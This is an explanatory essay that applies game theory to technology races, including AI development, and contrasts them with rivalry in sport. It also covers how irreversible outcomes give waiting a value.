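# Racing Dynamics and Competition over Irreversible, High-Stakes Technologies

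## Contests, races and the basic game theory

Racing dynamics are the patterns of behaviour that arise when rivals compete to finish first and each sets its pace partly by what it expects the others to do. Economists began to model them formally around 1980, in studies of firms competing to invent a product. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) follows that literature from its first models to recent work on artificial intelligence. Scholars of international relations use closely related models for arms races. Nearly all of this work uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Some of these races could end in an irreversible outcome, meaning one that nobody can undo within the time that matters without unacceptable expense or harm.

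When two chess players compete for a title, the loser can study the games and try again next year, and the spectators are no worse off whoever wins. Two laboratories might instead race to build a technology that would make the first to finish rich or powerful, but that could also cause a worldwide accident if it went wrong. This difference may explain why many people who would urge the chess players to try harder would want the laboratories to slow down.

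### Competition, contests and races

Competition is rivalry over a good that is excludable and that sharing uses up. One party can have such a good while the others go without, and whatever one party takes is no longer there for the rest. A gold medal meets both conditions, but a mathematical theorem does not, because one person's knowledge of it leaves it just as available to everyone else. Mathematicians do, however, compete for the credit of proving it first. A lottery is not a competition either, because luck decides who gets the money.

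In a contest, rivals spend effort or take risks to win a prize that they cannot all have. A race is a contest in which the prize, or most of it, goes to whoever finishes first. The competitor ahead is the leader and the one behind is the laggard. The chess match is a contest but not a race, because a quick win earns no more than a slow one. Unlike the laboratories, chess players also accept rules that make winning harder for the sake of having a game at all, which philosophers of sport call the lusory attitude.

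Competitors can still cooperate on other matters. Rival firms agree on technical standards while competing for customers, and two laboratories that want the same prize may both want to avoid the same accident.

### Chances, and costs to other people

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If two rival laboratories have an equal chance of winning a prize worth 100, each has an expected value of 50. If working overtime would raise one laboratory's chance to 60 percent, its expected value would rise by 10, so the overtime is worth paying up to 10 in wages. But if both work the same overtime, each still has an even chance, and its expected value is 50 minus the wages.

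An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a laboratory 5 units but adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected damage is 10 units. If the laboratory bears only a tenth of it, skipping the test leaves the laboratory 4 units better off and everyone else 9 units worse off in total. Some contests, such as a hard-fought chess match, impose almost no comparable harm on outsiders.

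Many race models describe the risk of disaster with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of getting through *t* years without disaster is e^(−λ*t*). At 2 percent a year, the chance of disaster is about 18 percent within ten years and about 63 percent within fifty. The total risk therefore depends on the length of exposure as well as the yearly rate. When the damage would be permanent, delay also has a benefit, called the value of waiting, because a decision-maker may learn more before committing.

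### The prisoner's dilemma

Let each laboratory choose between restraint, which means thorough testing before every step, and racing. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint.

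Mutual racing is this game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If one laboratory stopped racing while the other continued, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either laboratory could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. The two outcomes in which only one laboratory races are not equilibria either, because the restrained laboratory could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too.

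The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, latest substantive revision 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does.

Information alone does not help here. A laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back has even more reason to race, because the lone racer's payoff is 5. Taking turns does not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days and who each leave the other to harvest alone, because neither expects the favour to be returned. A remedy has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for racing would cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 and the payoff from mutual racing from 1 to −2, which would make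 restraint the dominant strategy. However, somebody must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when a state believes its survival is at stake.

### The stag hunt

Now suppose that a laboratory that races alone runs a 15 percent chance of an accident that would cost it 15. Its expected value from racing alone falls from 5 to 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 15 = 2. (The accident would lower the other racing payoffs too, but leaving them as they are keeps the ranking the same and the arithmetic short.)

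| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best by matching B's choice, restraining if B restrains (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and racing if B races (1 rather than 0). There are two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. The game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's fable about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some writers call it a trust dilemma.

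What A should do depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. Call that probability *q*. Restraint has an expected value of 3*q*, and racing has 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* exceeds one half. The threshold moves a great deal with the payoffs. In the encyclopedia's version the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and a hunter needs to be more than 75 percent sure of the partner. Katzke and Futerman put mutual restraint at 10, lone racing at 2, mutual racing at 1 and lone restraint at 0, which brings the threshold down to one in nine. (Their printed table yields this game only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first.)

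Assurance can solve this problem without punishment, because a side that is confident of the other's restraint already wants to restrain itself. Inspections can provide that confidence. So can a visible first step, although it would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when one hunter in the stag hunt moves first and the other can see it, rational players easily reach the good outcome.

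### Chicken

Now suppose a different payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma changes. One laboratory racing alone is fairly safe, but two racing against each other at full speed will probably cause a disaster, so mutual racing is worth −10 to each.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If B restrains, A does better by racing (5) than by restraining (3). If B races, A does better by restraining (0) than by racing (−10). The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one side races and the other restrains, and each side prefers the one where the other restrains. In a third, mixed-strategy equilibrium, each side restrains with probability 5/6. Restraint and racing then both have an expected value of 2.5, so neither side can gain by changing its odds. Both sides race, and probably meet disaster, one time in 36.

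The game of Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. *Social Dilemmas*, an online book, points out that a driver with good reason to think the opponent is suicidal should certainly swerve. The same structure also applies to milder situations, such as a school party for which every parent hopes another parent will bring the food.

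A player can win a game of chicken by credibly committing not to yield. If one laboratory visibly gives up its ability to slow down, its rival can only choose between yielding, for a payoff of 0, and refusing, for a payoff of −10, so it yields. The tactic is dangerous because if both laboratories commit at the same moment, neither can yield and disaster follows. It is safer for them to agree beforehand on a binding rule that sets who gives way and what that side receives in return.

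### Which game is a technology race?

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Other writers dispute the first pairing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy, but rejects it, in part because racing by one side makes racing by the other more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a stag hunt, because war, loss of control over the system, or the collapse of the winner's own political order could each make a lone victory worse than mutual restraint.

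They write that a "non-negligible" probability of such a result is enough, but the arithmetic above suggests that it is not. A laboratory that put the chance of the accident at 5 percent instead of 15 would expect 4 from racing alone, which is more than 3, so it would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt only once the chance passes 10 percent. Two well-informed people who disagree about the danger can therefore disagree about which game is being played, and so about whether inspections would be enough. Even in a stag hunt, fear can produce a race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a state that builds the system because it sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does and a 20 percent chance of losing everything to a rival if it does not.

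Risk that accumulates over time can also create a dilemma even when no single round contains one. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one, so there would be no dilemma without the risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who always play unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If their accumulated risk exceeds about 13 percent, both would have done better by always playing safe, although the unsafe option remains tempting in every round.

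### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that both laboratories restrain until one races, then race forever. Restraint throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) to each laboratory. A laboratory that races first gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is one half or more. In general, the threshold is the gain from racing against a restrained rival rather than restraining (here 5 − 3), divided by the difference between the payoff from racing against a restrained rival and the payoff when both race (5 − 1).

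The threat of retaliation cannot sustain restraint if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither side can retaliate after that round, so both race in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People in laboratory experiments roughly follow the theory. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had anonymous pairs play for money. They cooperated 9 percent of the time in one-off games and 38 percent when the chance of another round was three in four. In games with a known length, cooperation in the final round fell to about the one-off level. He also compared two sets of payoffs at a continuation probability of one half. The threshold for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium was about 0.45 for the first set and 0.54 for the second, so it was an equilibrium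 only in the first. Both players cooperated in under 3 percent of outcomes with the second set and almost 19 percent with the first, so mutual cooperation was uncommon even where the theory permits it.

Experience also affects how strongly people respond to the prospect of future rounds. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. As the chance of continuation rises from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, fitted cooperation in the opening round climbs from about 20 percent to 81 percent for people in their fifteenth repeated game, but only from 49 to 62 percent for people in their first. Laboratories in a race that happens once are more like the beginners, because they can't learn from repeated races how a rival responds.

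Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when a single round may end the game. With δ = 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. But if one round of unopposed racing has an even chance of winning outright, with a permanent prize worth 50 and no rival left to retaliate, cheating is worth 5 + 25 + 4.5 = 34.5. This exceeds the value of restraint, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating.

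A round that may end the game for both sides works differently, as Fudenberg and Koh show. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that ends their profits. Pacing means developing no faster than safety work can match. The firms can threaten to race forever after any breach of pacing. This threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing forever is worth at least as much to each firm as racing forever, provided the hazard is not so high that the firms would refuse to carry out the threat. With the growth and discount rates of one of their worked examples, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit. Racing is worth 0.345 under a constant hazard of 0.9, so the threat works, but it is worth 0.435 under a hazard of 0.3, so the threat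 fails.

Slow detection weakens the threat, even when the hazard is high enough to deter cheating under immediate detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can develop in secret for a fixed time before its rival can see the result. With the hazard at 0.9, the value of cheating is 0.345 when detection is immediate and rises towards 0.417 as the delay grows. If the delay is long enough, cheating is therefore worth more than pacing, which offers 0.4.

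## Why rivalry in games and sport can be fierce without great harm

Chess players can contest a title again next year, but sport has other features that limit the damage from rivalry, and most of them have little to do with whether anybody can undo the result:

- Each match starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one.
- The prize has limits. The winner gets a medal or a purse, but no lasting power over the losers.
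- The players consent, and they can stop.
- The harm stays among the players.
- A referee enforces rules that everybody knew beforehand.
- Each side needs the other to survive, because a champion without opponents has no matches to play.

Only the fresh start, and to some extent the limit on the prize, concern reversibility.

### Goals that matter only inside the game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978) the philosopher Bernard Suits tried to define games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) sets out his account in four elements. A game has a goal that people could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or crossing a line. Players may use only some means of reaching it. The rules forbid more efficient means, so a golfer can't drop the ball into the hole by hand and a marathon runner can't take a bicycle. The fourth element is the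 lusory attitude, the players' acceptance of these rules for the sake of the game. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

This account helps to explain why restrictions do so little harm in sport. Nobody needs the marathon runners to be at the finishing line, so banning bicycles delays nothing of value, whereas a rule that slowed the search for a vaccine would leave sick people waiting. López Frías (2025), in *Games as Windows and Remedies to Modern Society*, reports that Suits warned against taking games as a guide to moral conduct, because players treat the goal only as an excuse for the activity. A firefighter who started fires to practise putting them out would be treating an important goal in the same way.

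### When losing can benefit the loser

In *Competition as Cooperation*, the philosopher Nguyen builds on Suits to explain how a player can help an opponent by trying to beat him. The opponent must be engaged in "striving play", which means trying to win for the sake of the struggle. Winning is then a disposable end, which he cares about during the match and drops afterwards. Blocking his shot frustrates a temporary wish but gives him the struggle he came for.

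Besides the right attitude, players need an activity that suits them. Two people who enjoy intellectual combat but hate physical combat will gain from chess but not from boxing. Their skills must also be close enough for a real struggle. The game itself must be designed to turn attacks into interesting problems, unlike a contest of insults that lasts until somebody cries. Nguyen therefore gives part of the credit for a good match to the game's designer and to whoever runs the ranking system.

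Another philosopher of sport, Steven Weimer, thinks consent matters most. Nguyen replies with the case of an expert martial artist who picks out overconfident beginners, gets their consent and humiliates them. The expert keeps to the rules but gives the beginners nothing they value. Nguyen thinks consent is probably the right test for physical injuries, as when a boxer sues over a broken nose, but it doesn't settle whether the two sides did each other any good.

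Scott Kretchmar, a critic of cooperative accounts of sport, objects that athletes want to have won and still want it after the match. Nguyen concedes that for such players the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. This is a large concession for professional sport, where a defeat may lose an athlete a contract. Nguyen's account fits a weekly game between friends better than an Olympic final, so the rivalry in the final must be tolerable mainly for other reasons.

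### Why a champion needs strong opponents

Nguyen imagines turning down free lessons from a racquetball professional, because he would then outclass his wife and they would lose their close games. Professional athletes also have a financial reason to want their rivals to stay competitive. The economist Walter Neale called this the Louis-Schmeling paradox in *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports* (1964), after the heavyweight boxers Joe Louis and Max Schmeling. An ordinary firm usually earns more when its competitors disappear, but a heavyweight champion with no credible challenger has nobody to fight and so earns nothing.

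Suppose that revenue from a title fight is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the champion's chance of winning, and that an even fight brings in 100. At *p* = 0.9 the fight brings in 36, and at *p* = 1 it brings in nothing. A champion who receives 60 percent of the revenue earns 60 from the even fight and about 22 from the fight at *p* = 0.9.

A champion wants to win tonight, since losing would cost him the title, but he also has reason to fear a future without good challengers. Some leagues act on this shared interest in strong opponents by giving the weakest teams first choice of new players. A company that drove its last competitor out of a technology race would have no similar reason to regret it.

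Matching matters in business as well. In *The Ethics of Competition*, the economist Knight (1923) treated ability, effort and luck as the elements of a game and judged business by the standards people apply to games. He granted that competition is an efficient incentive for getting things done. But he objected that business pits strong contestants against weak ones, whereas a sports organiser would sort them into classes or handicap the stronger ones. The handicaps that do exist in business tend to favour the strong. He also objected that business dominates the lives of many people who don't like the game. Both complaints would stand even if people could recover from bankruptcy immediately.

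### Changing one feature at a time

Removing one feature from a chess title match, or a similar contest, while leaving the others in place can show how much that feature contributes.

If the loser of a chess match could never play competitively again, fewer people would enter, but those who did would have agreed to the terms, and nobody else would suffer. The rule would seem harsh and pointless rather than dangerous. Spectators would lose what Kretchmar calls redemption, in which a beaten player comes back to win.

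Being allowed to play again next year does not help a loser if the winner has taken his house and savings and he can no longer afford the train fare to the match. *Good Violence, Bad Violence* (Nguyen and Zagal, 2016) distinguishes "mere" violence, in which a player blocks an opponent's plans within the game, from "significant" violence, which damages the body or the basic resources a person needs for any plan at all. Most games contain only mere violence, though Nguyen and Zagal allow that high-stakes poker and combat sports may be exceptions. The loser would also have no fresh start if the prize were the power to write the rules of every later match. Limits on the prize therefore help to keep defeat reversible.

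Consent matters even when every injury heals. The philosopher J. S. Russell points out that a boxing match without consent is a beating. The beating is still wrong if the bruises fade within a week.

Motor racing shows the effect of harm to outsiders. In 1955 wreckage from a crashing car flew into the crowd at the Le Mans 24-hour race and killed more than 80 people. The drivers had accepted the risks, the race had officials and known rules, and the organisers held it again the following year. Switzerland nevertheless banned circuit racing for decades.

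An umpire can keep a game from turning into a different kind of contest, even when nothing permanent is at stake. In an 1887 baseball match described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Louisville player who had just scored obstructed Brooklyn's catcher so that a team-mate could score as well. The rules forbade interference only by base runners, and he was no longer a base runner. The umpire called the team-mate out anyway, and the rules were later changed. Russell argues that a literal ruling would have invited more obstruction, until the players were wrestling instead of playing baseball.

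Rivals' need for each other does little to restrain them during a bout, because a boxer who sees a chance of a knockout takes it. It matters more between bouts, when promoters and leagues decide how to keep the next contest worth watching.

### Boxing, duelling and other hard cases

In November 1982 the South Korean boxer Duk Koo Kim died of a brain injury after a title fight against Ray Mancini. He had consented to the fight, a referee was in the ring, and no spectator was hurt. The World Boxing Council responded by cutting its title fights from 15 rounds to 12. Boxing remained legal in most countries, so many societies knowingly permit a contest in which some competitors will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a continuing dispute over whether they should. Nicholas Dixon would ban blows to the head to protect boxers' autonomy, but would still allow blows between the head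 and the waist. Others reply that a ban would drive the sport underground, where it might do more harm.

Most countries that permit boxing do not permit duelling, though duels also had consent, agreed rules and officials of a kind, called seconds. A duel was much more likely to end in death than a boxing match, and a duellist had no interest in keeping his opponent available for next year. Consent to a duel was also doubtful. Before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote that he opposed duelling on religious and moral grounds, but he fought because he believed that refusing would end his usefulness in public life. If two men would both prefer a society without duels, a ban spares them from having to choose between fighting and losing their public standing.

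Brain injury in American football is harder to judge because it can build up over a career and produce symptoms years later. Players carry the damage from one game to the next, even though the score resets. A 20-year-old can weigh the risk of a broken leg more easily than his risk of dementia at 50, which nobody has measured. Mike McNamee and a colleague urge caution about banning the sport, arguing that people may reasonably give up some future autonomy for a life they value. Their argument is stronger when players know the odds. Angelo Corlett bases his case for ending college football on the medical costs that the public has to bear, which extend the harm beyond the players.

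A career-ending foul breaks the terms on which the victim agreed to play. In 2004 the hockey player Todd Bertuzzi punched Steve Moore from behind during a game in Vancouver. Moore suffered neck fractures and never played in the National Hockey League again. He had consented to the hard collisions that the rules allow, but not to being punched from behind. Bertuzzi pleaded guilty to assault and was back in the league in 2005. The league could start a new season but could not restore Moore's career, so the same event can be reversible for an organisation and irreversible for one of its members.

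A professional player whose club drops him after a bad season loses his livelihood even if no one fouled or injured him. How reversible that loss is depends on what he can do next. A 19-year-old with a university place may recover within a year, while a 34-year-old who left school for the sport may never earn as much again. Savings, insurance or training for other work can make the loss more reversible without changing how the sport is played.

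### The hockey-helmet problem

Sport also restricts how hard people may compete, sometimes at the players' own request. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with the severe head injury that Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had recently suffered from a hockey stick. Don Awrey, another player, announced that he would now wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but television viewers could see that he did not. One player told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but he did it because the others did. He added that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

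According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, though the column gives no figures. Its explanation is that hockey rewards relative performance. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, but he loses that advantage once his opponents take off their helmets too.

Suppose that a player who goes without a helmet against a helmeted opponent gains 4 and the opponent loses 4. Going without a helmet also adds a risk of injury, which the player values at −3.

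| | B wears a helmet | B goes bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **A wears a helmet** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A goes bareheaded** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Playing without a helmet raises each player's payoff by 1, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players take the extra risk and neither gains an advantage. The dilemma also weakens the argument that players consent to the risk. A player who skates without a helmet has chosen the risk, but his choice doesn't show that he prefers a league in which everybody takes it.

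Schelling extends the dilemma to many players and asks how large a group must be before its members gain from restraint that others refuse to share. With the payoffs above, let *h* be the share of a large league that wears helmets. A helmeted player then expects −4(1 − *h*) and a bareheaded one expects 4*h* − 3, which is always 1 more. If a quarter of the players wear helmets, they get −3 each, the same as if everybody went bareheaded, and members of any larger group do better. But the group is unstable, because the bareheaded players get −2 when a quarter wear helmets, so each member would gain by leaving.

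The players' own explanations suggest that some of them faced a different game. If Green's injury leads them to value the risk at −5 instead of −3, wearing a helmet is better whatever the other player does. But if ridicule also lowers a player's payoff by 2 when he wears a helmet and his opponent does not, each player wants to match the other, as in the stag hunt. Against a bareheaded opponent, a helmet is then worth −6 and going without is worth −5. Against a helmeted opponent, a helmet is worth 0 and going without −1. This fits the account of the man who went without because the others did.

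Among such players, a helmet rule would need little enforcement. Schelling adds that a compulsory rule can change the payoffs simply by existing. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

### Doping

The same kind of model applies to doping. Suppose two athletes of equal ability compete for a prize worth 100. If only one of them dopes, that athlete has an 80 percent chance of winning. The drug also harms the health of any athlete who uses it, a loss equivalent to 20.

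| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A dopes** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

Doping is worth 10 more than staying clean whatever the rival does, so both dope and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both stayed clean. An expected penalty of more than 10 would remove the temptation. That requires a penalty above 20 if tests catch half the dopers, and above 100, the value of the whole prize, if they catch one in ten.

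Some athletes might stay clean if they trusted their rivals to do so. Suppose guilt lowers an athlete's payoff by 15 if he dopes against a clean rival, but not if he dopes against another doper. Against a clean rival, he then gets 45 from doping and 50 from staying clean. Against a doper, he still prefers to dope. For two such athletes, doping is a stag hunt, and credible tests would help by reassuring them as well as by threatening them. Lance Armstrong gave an excuse of this kind when he confessed to doping. López Frías recounts that Armstrong appealed to a common belief among cyclists that nobody could win the Tour de France without drugs. Armstrong also attributed his decision to a win-at-all-costs attitude, so reassurance alone might not have stopped him.

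The dilemma depends on the drug doing harm. If it were free and perfectly safe, both athletes would still take it, but each would have an expected value of 50, the same as if both had stayed clean. A ban on such a drug would need another justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of doping compare drugs with accepted aids such as cushioned running shoes and graphite rackets. Opponents answer that the purpose of sport is to display athletic excellence, and that drugs defeat this purpose. Others accept that doping is wrong but think policing it costs too much and violates athletes' rights.

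### Swimsuits and spending limits

Swimming's rules on suits exist almost entirely to protect the purpose of the contest rather than to prevent injury. In 2008 and 2009 swimmers began to race in suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane, which reduced drag and, in some designs, increased buoyancy. They set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome. The sport's governing body banned the suits from January 2010 and limited swimmers to textile ones that cover less of the body.

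The ban on the new swimsuits wasn't needed to protect anyone from lasting injury, and swimmers could go back to the old suits at any time. If every swimmer wore the best new suit, most of the advantage would cancel out, as it does when every hockey player takes off his helmet. The main objection was that equipment was deciding too much of the result in a contest meant to compare swimmers. The ban didn't undo everything, because times set in the new suits stayed in the record books.

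Teams can also cancel out one another's spending. If two equally skilled motor-racing teams each spend 400 million dollars on a season, their chances against each other are the same as if each had spent 145 million. Formula One capped spending at 145 million dollars per team for 2021, before adjustments and excluding some large items, such as drivers' pay. The cap limits this waste and helps weaker teams stay in business, which also helps the stronger teams because they need opponents.

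A spending cap requires inspection, since a team that secretly overspends gains an advantage over those that comply. The governing body examines the teams' accounts. After finding that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 cap, it fined the team 7 million dollars and cut its permitted aerodynamic testing by 10 percent. Even if every team complied, some rivalry in spending would remain, because a rich team can still offer more for the best driver.

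### Two purposes for limiting competition

Sporting rules can prevent lasting injury, protect the point of the contest, or do both.

| Rule | Prevents lasting injury | Protects the point of the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory hockey helmets | Yes | Hardly |
| Shorter boxing matches | Yes | Hardly |
| Ban on harmful drugs | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on obstruction in baseball | Slightly | Yes |
| Ban on polyurethane swimsuits | No | Yes |
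| Spending cap in motor racing | No | Yes, and keeps opponents in business |

The swimsuit ban and the spending cap are evidence against using reversibility as the test of whether rivalry needs limits. Competitors could have reversed their choices the following season in both cases, but officials still had good reason to intervene. Either each competitor was paying for an advantage that the others would copy, or the contest no longer measured what people wanted it to measure. The Taipei Times column defends overtime rules on similar grounds. One worker can improve the odds of promotion by staying late, but if everybody stays late, the odds are roughly what they were before. Boxing is also evidence against the test, because many countries allow it even though some of its injuries are permanent.

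Officials can safely wait longer to make a rule when the harm from waiting can be undone. Swimming's governing body could watch two seasons of racing in the new suits, then change the rules because it disliked the results, with little lasting harm. The World Boxing Council also learned from experience, but it shortened its title fights only after the boxer Duk Koo Kim had died from injuries he suffered in a fight.

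## What makes an outcome irreversible, and why that gives waiting a value

Swimming's governing body could go back to textile suits, but the World Boxing Council could not undo Duk Koo Kim's death. In one sense, the swimmers' choices were also final, because nobody can swim the 2009 season again. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) takes up this objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Time runs only one way, so any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. For example, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else.

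Sunstein answers that people who worry about irreversible harm mean a large and lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for a special policy. He also suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, depending on how much it would cost to restore what was lost. The couple can go somewhere else next July for the price of the tickets, but no payment will bring a dead boxer back to his family. The objection shows that nobody can repeat a moment, but people usually care whether they can recover what they valued in it.

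### Kinds of irreversibility

Losses differ in what people could undo, who could do it, what it would cost and how long it would take.

| Kind of loss | What people could undo | Who could do it | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The project, but not all the spending | The owner | The price paid minus the resale value; often months |
| Technological lock-in | The shared standard | Most of its users, acting together | Rises with the number of users; often years |
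| Permanent loss of a resource | Sometimes a partial substitute | Landowners or governments | High or prohibitive; decades or never |
| Permanent loss of political control | In principle, the regime | People who have lost power, or outsiders | Possibly a war; generations or never |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nobody | No cost would be enough |

A sunk cost is spending that can't be recovered. Sunstein's examples include advertising and office equipment, which sells second-hand for much less than it cost new. These losses are usually modest, but they can make people reluctant to reverse a larger decision. In a 1989 environmental case, the American judge Stephen Breyer warned that officials may have a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down existing projects. A project may therefore stay in place even when its owner could undo it.

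Lock-in occurs when each user of a technology stays with it because the others do. Railways in the American South once used a wider track than those in most of the country. In 1886 their owners agreed on a date and moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Millions of independent users would have found it much harder to agree on a date.

When a resource is lost, a substitute may replace only part of its value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that a regrown forest on farmland can look much like the old one but have different ecological features. Sunstein thinks money is a poor substitute for a species because people value the two in different ways. He doesn't conclude that a species is infinitely valuable, since people will give up some things to protect it but not others.

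Loss of political control is unusual because it takes away the means of reversing it. Voters who regret a tax can elect another government, but they cannot use an election to restore free elections once they have lost them. Even a temporary loss can last a lifetime. The Communist Party ruled Russia from 1917 to 1991, so someone who was 20 when it took power would have been 94 when it fell. Past dictatorships ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or foreign states defeated them, so a permanent loss would require a regime that none of these events could end. It is uncertain whether any technology could make such a regime possible.

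If another species goes extinct, people might one day recreate it, but human extinction would leave nobody to try to repair the damage or learn from the mistake.

### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so she is indifferent between a certain 10 and an even gamble between gaining 60 and losing 40. Two papers from 1974 showed that even she sometimes has reason to be cautious about an irreversible choice with a positive expected value.

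Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, consider whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation. If the authorities keep the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but once they log it they can't restore it. When they are unsure what the forest is worth and expect to learn more, keeping it has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reaches a similar result for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral.

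Suppose a technology will turn out to be worth either 60 or −40, with equal odds, and nobody can withdraw it once it is built. Waiting a year would reveal which value is correct. Building now has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−40) = 10. A developer who waits will build only if the technology is worth 60, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. The value of waiting is the 20 gained over building now.

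All of that 20 comes from avoiding the bad outcome. If the good outcome were worth 100 instead of 60, building now would be worth 30 and waiting 50, so the value of waiting would still be 20. If the bad outcome were −60 instead of −40, building now would be worth 0 and waiting still 30, so the value of waiting would rise to 30.

### When the value of waiting disappears

If the developer can withdraw a bad technology for free, building now is also worth 30, because the developer keeps the 60 if the technology turns out well and loses nothing if it doesn't. Waiting then has no advantage. More generally, *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* concludes that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a reversible investment.

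When a technology is partly reversible, the value of waiting is lower and is proportional to the cost of withdrawal. If withdrawal costs *c*, where *c* is at most 40, building now is worth 30 − *c*/2, so waiting is worth *c*/2 more. For example, if withdrawal costs 10, waiting is worth 5 more. This calculation doesn't require deciding whether the technology is "really" irreversible.

Waiting also has no advantage if the developer learns nothing during the year, because the odds are still even and building is still worth 10. Between these extremes, suppose that a year's research gives the right answer with probability *r*. A developer who then builds only if the result is favourable expects 0.5 × *r* × 60 − 0.5 × (1 − *r*) × 40, which equals 50*r* − 20. If the research is right 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 20, or 10 more than building now. If it is right 60 percent of the time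 or less, waiting adds nothing, because an unfavourable result is not reliable enough to justify changing the decision to build.

The example has so far assumed that nothing is lost by waiting. In practice the developer may lose a year's income, or a rival may build first. Some losses from delay are themselves irreversible, as when patients die before a drug is ready. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) therefore says to invest only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting. In the example, the developer should build now only if it would lose more than 20 by waiting a year.

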